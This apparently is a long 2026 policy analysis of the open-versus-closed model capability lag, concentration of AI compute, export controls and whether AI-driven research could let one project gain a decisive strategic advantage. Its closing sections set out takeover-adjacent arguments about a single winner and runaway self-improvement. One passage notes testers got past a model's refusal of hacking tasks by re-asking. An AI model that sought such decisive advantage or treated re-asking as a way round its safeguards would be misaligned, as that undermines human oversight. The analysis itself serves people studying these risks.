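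CAISI combines the results using a simpler version of the ECI's formula, in which every question has the same slope. On this scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI's eight-month estimate of the lag may be imprecise. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the five equally weighted fields each depended on a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can't check the program-translation test because CAISI hasn't published it. People often complain that CAISI's scores are hard to combine with other people's. For example, it gives Opus 4.6 63% on the abstract puzzles, while the official figure is about 69%, partly because the two average the results differently.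 That matters less for the lag, since CAISI treats all the models alike. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

In hacking, the lag seems to grow with the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models of four months earlier. It then tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably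 the best open model at the time.

Results can also depend on who runs the model. Testers who want to keep their questions private often avoid the developer's service, particularly for Chinese models, and use a copy hosted by another company. If that company has set it up badly, the model scores lower and the lag looks longer. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented chips, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models, and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

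Almost all these estimates also leave out the time between training a closed model and releasing it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, the public waited 114 days for Fable. Open developers also delay releases, but an outsider estimating how long a leading developer had an ability to itself should probably add something to the published lag.

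### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a developer of closed models found a way to make models much more useful. Rivals then worked out the method and copied it, so the gap opened and closed in cycles. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview in the second era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the third. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up roughly halves with each era.

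Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the third figure depends on which model starts the era. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

AISI provides better evidence that the lag is shrinking, at least in hacking. It measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in 2026. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, which is hard to believe because open-model developers still learn so much from the leaders.

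Other measures show that the lag has grown since early 2025. Mozilla put the closed models' lead at eight percentage points in January 2024, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. By Mozilla's measure, the lead was close to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, and 3.3 points in mid-2026. The comparison of public and private tests also found the smallest gap around R1's release. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, although the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one five months.

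A third possibility is that progress in programming hides a lack of progress elsewhere. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, found an average lag of just under five months across 18 measures, with almost no change over time. The lag in programming fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag in most other areas grew moderately. The post predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open model on Raschka's chart was three months behind. Interconnects also expects open models to stay close in programming, because there is a lot of public code to learn from and computers can check the results.

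The lag probably shrank from 2023 to early 2025 and has had no clear trend since. Kimi K3, which caused much of the excitement in July 2026, fits this reading. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind and noted that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Thezvi also pointed out that models now improve more in a month than they used to, so a lag that stays the same in months can still mean a wider gap in ability.

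In late November 2026, press reports suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. These forecasts relied on unnamed sources and on expectations about delayed models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. On Raschka's measure, the lag would reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if no open model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before then. That would be a long wait by recent standards, since Moonshot alone released stronger open models in January, April, July and November 2026. But a chip shortage could slow that pace.

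### Having the weights and running them

The best open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format, according to Tom's Hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold the weights. Mozilla recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to customers.

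Smaller open models are considerably weaker. In September 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the best closed model by only three points on Artificial Analysis' index. But in Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. For someone with a single chip, the size limit therefore accounts for far more of the gap than the lack of access to closed models. However, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

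Most customers don't need their own chips, because many cloud companies rent out access to open models. Competition among them pushes prices down. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. Fireworks, one of these cloud companies, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI had handled through its API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

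### How much people use open models

The best public data on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. By late 2025, open models processed nearly a third of its tokens. In May 2026, customers used the leading Chinese developers' models about as much as the leading American developers' models. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would give the Chinese developers about 64% of the two groups' combined tokens. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* cites a similar figure for companies' use of OpenRouter, where the Chinese share rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. By August, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens were open, and seven of those were Chinese.

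Some models use many more tokens per task than others, so request counts are a useful check on token counts. Open models took longer to lead in requests than in tokens. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports that August 2026 was the first month in which an open model received the most requests on OpenRouter. A DeepSeek model took first place from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks.

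Open models' share of revenue is far smaller. They earned 4% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That figure is about a year older than the August token ranking, so the two don't describe the same market. Comparing it with the share of tokens in late 2025 suggests that closed models earned roughly 12 times as much per token as open ones.

Cheap tokens explain much of that difference, but closed models also seem to get more of the work that companies depend on. In Mozilla's September survey of developers, 79% used open models, but 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, so Mozilla had little reason to understate their use. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, and its data excludes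 companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open models' share of all AI work is therefore probably well below their share of OpenRouter's tokens.

### A floor under what outsiders have

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so people without access to the leading system can still use open-weight models. If a closed system refused some kind of work, its former customers would have to use models roughly as capable as the frontier was several months earlier, or perhaps eight to ten months earlier for the kinds of work that private tests measure. They would lose only the ability to do work that had become possible since then.

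This has already happened on a small scale. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was hit by a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the request. According to @IT, Hugging Face defended itself with an open GLM model instead. Open models may also refuse work, but the people running them can often get past a refusal. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers asked again.

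The minimum capability that open-weight models give outsiders is lower for some than for others. Those who can't afford a cluster of chips depend on cloud companies, which a government can regulate. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. In December 2026, such a ban would have left American companies with open models about three months further behind the frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's chart, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

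The floor also rises only while developers keep publishing better models, and some have become less willing to do so. Meta, once the leading open developer, did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Moonshot set stricter licence terms for Kimi K3 than for K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. Developers are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

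Companies that earn their money from other products, such as Nvidia, have more reason to keep releasing open models. Alibaba, for example, can use them to draw customers to its cloud service. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have a harder time, since any cloud company can offer their models at a lower price. China's government treats open models as part of its national strategy and supports several developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Its policy may therefore matter more than any one company's finances.

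If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag would grow by a month every month, but the models already in circulation would still do everything they do now. RedMonk judges that open models became good enough for much practical work between April and July 2026. Even years later, people could therefore do that work without the leading system, but they would depend on it for newer and harder work for much longer than they do today.

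## Who holds the computing power

A customer can switch to another model only if somebody has the chips to run it.

### Owners and users

Most AI chips belong to a few American technology companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, though this figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that they rented abroad.

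Companies often use chips that others own. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, because they also need chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. The share of chips each developer uses is a better guide than the share it owns to how much work its models could do today, but ownership matters more when a contract ends or a customer stops paying.

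Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. One of them, SpaceXAI, is the former xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 10% |
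| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had. The total reached 1.9 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW the year before that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from these figures and the power that each type of chip draws, assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, was only 6% lower.

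Anthropic's figure comes from a less neutral source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, but Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. Amazon had also installed about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at a single campus in Indiana, which supports the 1.4 GW figure.

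The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta involve more guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation and that DeepMind used 46% of them. Google has said that its cloud business gets about half of its machine-learning compute, but it hasn't said how much of either half DeepMind uses. Meta hasn't disclosed how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its recommendation systems, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the split "pretty rough".

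### How concentrated the users are

Of the five developers, OpenAI had the most compute, but only about a ninth of the world total. That total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running, the total used in the table's last column. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, which would raise OpenAI's share to 15% and the five developers' combined share to about half, rather than 38%.

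The rest probably goes to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to AI for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. Some owners of these chips could instead use them to run an open-weight language model for customers whom a leading system refuses, but they would have to give up whatever the chips are doing now.

The five developers' shares of compute give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,220. That is high by the standards of American merger policy, but no developer is close to the EU's 50% mark for dominance. If withholding work required more than half of the five developers' combined compute, OpenAI and DeepMind would each have 30% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and the other three about 13% each, because OpenAI and DeepMind are the only pair with a majority. Any three developers also have a majority, except Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together.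 Anthropic would therefore have no more power than SpaceXAI, despite having almost twice the compute. No developer would have a veto, since any four together have more than half the compute.

That last result holds up well against errors in the estimates. Even if DeepMind were using 2.55 million H100e, the top of its range, and the others were at their central figures, it would have 36% of the compute and 40% of the power but would still lack a veto.

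The division of power among the five is much less robust. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic had already had Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, and nothing else had been different, any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would have had a majority. Each would therefore have had a third of the power, and Meta and SpaceXAI would have had none. But DeepMind and Anthropic would have had a majority by only about 10,000 H100e, which is far less than the error in any of the estimates.

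Epoch AI has not published newer figures for the five, but Anthropic has probably caught up with OpenAI or come close. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year. Some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

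### Where the shares are heading

If a developer's compute grows by a factor of G a year while the world's grows by a factor of w, then after t years

share = starting share × (G/w)^t

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration, which it calls naive, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and both growth rates continue. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

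*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a more detailed projection made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It projects that world compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading developer's compute 3.4-fold. The table applies these and other growth rates to the shares at the end of 2025. The world growth rate in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

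| Yearly growth | Two leaders go from 20% to 50% | One leader goes from 11% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders 4-fold, world 3-fold | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| Leaders 3.4-fold, world 2.25-fold | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Leaders 4-fold, world 2.5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |

On these assumptions, a single developer would have most of the world's compute between early 2029 and the spring of 2031. Two developers together would have most of it much sooner. But if they had about 40% each, neither could withhold most of the work unless the other, or several smaller developers, joined in.

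Dean's April 2025 forecast has been close so far. It predicted that the world would have 18 million H100e of AI compute by the end of that year, and Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold. The forecast gives the leading developer 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. At Epoch AI's growth rates, OpenAI would have about 19% by then. Both projections imply that a majority for one developer is still some years away.

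Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the leaders' expansion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth may already be slowing, though. Revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, then took about four months to double again.

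Developers don't need all the money in advance, because lenders will provide it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing plans that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided most of it because Broadcom and Google had promised to cover part of the losses if rent payments stopped. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, aim to provide OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The two developers had about 3.3 GW between them at the end of 2025.

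The supply of chips and data centres looks like a tighter limit than money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. By May, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If OpenAI had to pay 30% more for all its computing, tripling its spending would buy only 2.3 times as much, and its share of the world's compute would stop growing. Long contracts at older prices protect it from some of the increase.

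The cloud companies can't expand indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the five largest would begin investing more than the cash their operations generate in the third quarter of 2026. Total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling every year, investment would then have to more than double annually, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The leaders' shares could therefore rise quickly for a few years, but the growth rates in the table are unlikely to last until 2031 without an economic transformation.

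### What the compute does

Developers use compute to train models, to run experiments that might improve the next model, and to run copies for customers and their own staff. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research (including training) and serving users. The half that served users was roughly 5% of the world's compute, and each of its models used less than that. A developer's share of compute therefore overstates how much of the world's work one trained model could withhold.

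The size of a developer's own fleet can understate the computing power that runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI may not be able to redirect to other work. Epoch AI thinks these chips could add computing power equal to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Because OpenAI uses only half of its fleet to serve customers, that would increase the computing power serving its models by about half.

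Dean expects research to take a growing share of the leading developer's compute. By late 2027, the developer would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 22% to generate training data, 20% for training runs and only 13% for customers. If it had a fifth of the world's compute, it would serve customers with less than 3% of the world total. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and it depends on AI systems taking over much of AI research. A developer in that position might be far ahead in research but still quite easy to replace in everyday work.

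The number of copies a chip can run depends mainly on memory. Dean gives an example with 1,000 future chips, each about as powerful as 100 H100s, running a model with ten trillion parameters. The weights take up 5 of the 17.8 terabytes of memory on each chip. Most of the rest holds records of conversations in progress, with room for about 440 at once. The 1,000 chips could therefore run about 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. If the developer spread the model over groups of ten chips and gave each group only ten conversations, it would have 1,000 copies, but each would write 1,350 tokens a second. Which arrangement gets more work done depends on whether the work divides easily into parts.

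The number of AI agents that a given stock of chips can run also depends on the size of the model. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. Outsiders with a minority of the chips could therefore run most of the world's agents, although each would be less capable.

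Converting chips to H100e can also mislead, because the measure counts only the calculations a chip can do per second. Agents also depend heavily on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer with newer chips could therefore run a larger share of the world's agents than its share of H100e.

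Even so, a developer with a very large share of compute would probably have most of the frontier-level agents without being far ahead in quality. Suppose one developer had 60% of the world's compute and its nearest rival had 15%. If they ran models of similar size and each used the same fraction of its compute to serve customers, the first would have four times as many agents running. But its lead in quality would be only about four and a half months by the catch-up formula, assuming a catch-up rate of 10 and fourfold yearly growth for both.

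### Landlords and chip suppliers

Renting computing power makes OpenAI and Anthropic less independent than their shares of it suggest. Two of the companies Anthropic rents from, Google and SpaceX, develop competing models. From 2027, Anthropic will also have about 3.5 GW of Google's TPU chips, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. That is two and a half times the total capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

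Long contracts protect Anthropic from losing its chips suddenly, as long as it keeps paying. The deal for its first large set of leased TPUs runs for five years, and if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Fluidstack is the direct tenant at Lake Mariner, one of the data centres that developers are building for Anthropic's use. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can take over the lease.

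This would be a serious weakness for a bloc. If Anthropic's models refused paying work, Anthropic would earn less, and after enough missed payments its chips could pass to other companies, including rivals, which could use them to serve the customers the models had turned away. A laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, could go without revenue for much longer, but its parent could give the chips to another part of the business without waiting for a default.

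Further up the supply chain, a few manufacturers have far larger shares than any AI developer. Dean estimated that Nvidia accounted for about 60% of the AI compute sold in 2023 and 2024, with Google's chips making up most of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for advanced chip manufacturing, and SK Hynix of South Korea had about 60% of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

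TSMC comes closer than any other player in AI to being able to block growth in computing power. If it stopped production, other manufacturers would be far too small to fill the gap quickly. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, so each developer would keep roughly the share it already had. Because the world's compute is growing two- or threefold a year, a long stoppage would greatly affect any developer that was counting on new chips to catch up.

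### Export controls

Governments can also change who gets the chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until late 2026 Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. For example, Singapore-based Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

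The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times the limit.

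The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected sites. That would help it serve customers, but a large training run needs many chips working closely together.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, though they must file monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries.

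The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation. There are already signs that the rule is having an effect, though. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

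Even completely successful export controls would hardly change the largest shares of compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If all of that had gone to everyone else in proportion to what they already had, OpenAI's share of the world's compute would have risen from about 11% to 12%. The controls matter more for who can replace a leading system. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, and if they fall further behind, so does the best model that customers can download when a leading developer refuses to serve them.

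Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for stricter controls. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping chip smuggling, restricting access to overseas data centres and preventing distillation. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, which also helps them find better methods, and Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as models do more of the research. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

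An elevenfold advantage alone wouldn't produce a lead that long. With a catch-up rate of 10, the formula gives a lag of about eight months if both sides' compute grows fourfold a year, and about 11 months if China benefits only from better chips. To reach 19 months, the catch-up rate would also have to fall to 3, for example because Chinese developers could no longer learn much from American models. Anthropic's figure is possible, but it depends as much on keeping methods secret as on controlling chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. Even a long lead over Chinese developers would be shared by several American ones, so it wouldn't make any one system dominant.

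### Merged and state-run projects

A merger could create a dominant holder of compute at once. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 54% of the five developers' compute. As one project, they would have had all the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and the HHI would have risen from about 2,220 to 3,690. They would have had only about 21% of the world's compute, so outsiders with open-weight models would have had plenty of chips. But those outsiders couldn't have matched the best models, and the merger would have left far fewer developers who could.

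One argument for a merger is that rivalry makes developers careless. Anthropic warns that a close race with China would push companies to release models faster and with less safety testing. The same reasoning applies to a close race between American companies, and a single project would have no domestic rivals. It would also have only one set of model weights to protect from theft.

However, the gain in speed would be small. By the catch-up formula, doubling a leader's compute adds about two months to its lead over a follower whose compute is growing fourfold a year. Combining the two research teams might add more, since each would learn what the other had kept secret.

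However, if the only frontier project had a long slump or a serious fault in its model, customers would have no comparable alternative. Meta's long slump mattered little to customers because they could turn to other developers. The people who ran a single project would also have enormous power, with no rival of similar strength to limit how they used it. And a merger might persuade China to combine its own developers, which would replace several races with a single, more dangerous one.

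Dean already expects something like this in China, with the country's compute moving towards a single national effort by 2027. At the end of 2025, Chinese owners held just over 5% of the world's compute, or about a million H100e. If the government had pooled all of it, the project would have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic. But it would have had to take chips from every other use, and many of those chips were less advanced than the ones American developers rent.

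The US government could concentrate far more computing power than it would by merging developers, because the cloud companies that own most of the world's AI chips are American too. If it directed all the compute of the five largest to one project, that project would have about 70% of the world's total. This is probably the only way for a single project to get a majority within a year or two. It would shut down or displace much of the cloud computing, advertising and other services that now run on those chips, so it is hard to imagine outside a national emergency. To produce a dominant system, the project's managers would also have to use most of the chips for one model. If they ran several models, as the large developers do now, the bloc could have several members even though the compute had a single owner.

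## Whether a small lead would grow once AI does AI research

No developer is likely to have most of the world's compute before 2029, because data centres take a long time to build. Software can improve much faster, so a lead of a few months could grow much larger before then if AI systems took over the work of improving AI.

### The argument for a single winner

The argument that one project will end up far ahead of all the others depends on five claims:

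1. AI systems will come to do most AI research.
2. Better systems will do this research faster, so progress will speed up.
3. One project will reach this point before the others.
4. The others won't be able to copy its advances in time.
5. The gap will become large enough for the leader to overpower everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a small lead would grow. An AI that improves its own design also becomes a better designer, whereas human researchers don't get cleverer with each discovery. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a critical point and grows explosively just above it.

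In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual time gap between projects. If a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would probably finish its takeoff before the second began, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) calls a takeoff this fast a hard takeoff.

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that a slower takeoff could also produce a single winner. He imagined an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a lead of four months to three years, depending on the speed, could then be enough, equivalent to about 30 years at the historical pace. The leader could keep its lead partly by hoarding its innovations. He later concluded that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw, and offered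 an improved version.

Hanson doubted that one project could pull away from the others. He thought that AI, like other technologies, improves through many small innovations, and that every project gets most of what it uses from elsewhere, by trade or imitation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against a sudden start, because several developers will have AI that is good at AI research before any has AI that is excellent at it. Progress should therefore speed up gradually and in several places, so that no project suddenly speeds up while the others continue at the old pace. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought a slow takeoff would give competitors time to catch up.

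### How a constant lag becomes a large gap

Even a gradual speed-up could greatly increase the leader's advantage. Suppose a developer's output doubles every D months, and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's output is then always

2^(L/D)

times the rival's. The table shows the result for a three-month lag, which is about how long another developer typically takes to match a record-setting model. The last column assumes four rivals, all three months behind.

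| Output doubles every | Leader's output compared with one rival's | Leader's share of the five developers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 23% |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 30% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 67% |
| Half a month | 64 times | 94% |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled about every four months in the first part of 2026, so the second row is close to recent growth. A leader in the last row would be dominant by almost any standard, even though its rivals would be no further behind in time than in the other rows.

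But a faster pace could also shorten the lag. If researchers everywhere found better methods twice as fast, r in the catch-up formula would rise from 10 to 100. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no growth in that compute, would then be six months behind instead of 12. Because progress would be twice as fast, the ratio between leader and follower would stay the same.

A small lead would grow mainly if the leader could keep the speed-up to itself. Suppose it starts three months ahead and then works at twice its rivals' pace for a year. It makes two years of progress while they make one, and they would then need 15 months at their own pace to get to where it is.

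### When progress would speed itself up

Progress can speed up for a while without becoming a runaway loop. The research organisation Forethought has studied whether better software alone, without more chips, could cause such a loop. For that to happen, each doubling of software quality must take less time than the last.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of software quality lets them work twice as fast, but new ideas get harder to find. Progress then speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. If each takes 1.5 times as much and the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven. On paper, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each instead takes three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months.

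In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) thought that historical data on AI research made a runaway loop plausible. Any such loop would eventually stop because software has limits. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore also models how far software is from those limits and how much AI would initially speed up research.

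Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They multiply three numbers:

- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- how much one more ECI point raises research effort
- how many ECI points models gain when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient

If the product is above 1, progress speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, one more ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

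To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out, AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. By 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the researchers' estimate is very likely too high.

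The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% would take less than a doubling. Much of the difference could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures in place of the fourfold gain, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, fairly close to Naam's range.

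The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough for progress to run away. But at that rate, better algorithms and fourfold yearly growth in compute would raise models' scores by about 24 ECI points a year, and the actual gain has been 14 or 15, so the real threshold is probably well above 7%. The calculation gives no reason to think that progress was running away by mid-2026, but it can't rule out that happening soon, since AI's help with research has been growing.

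### Limits from chips, people and data

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. If a developer gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to use the chips. Eth and Davidson also point out that training a system from scratch takes months. They believe there are ways round both problems, partly because better algorithms have also tended to reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

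Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for algorithms that, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs:

capability = min(A, T) × T

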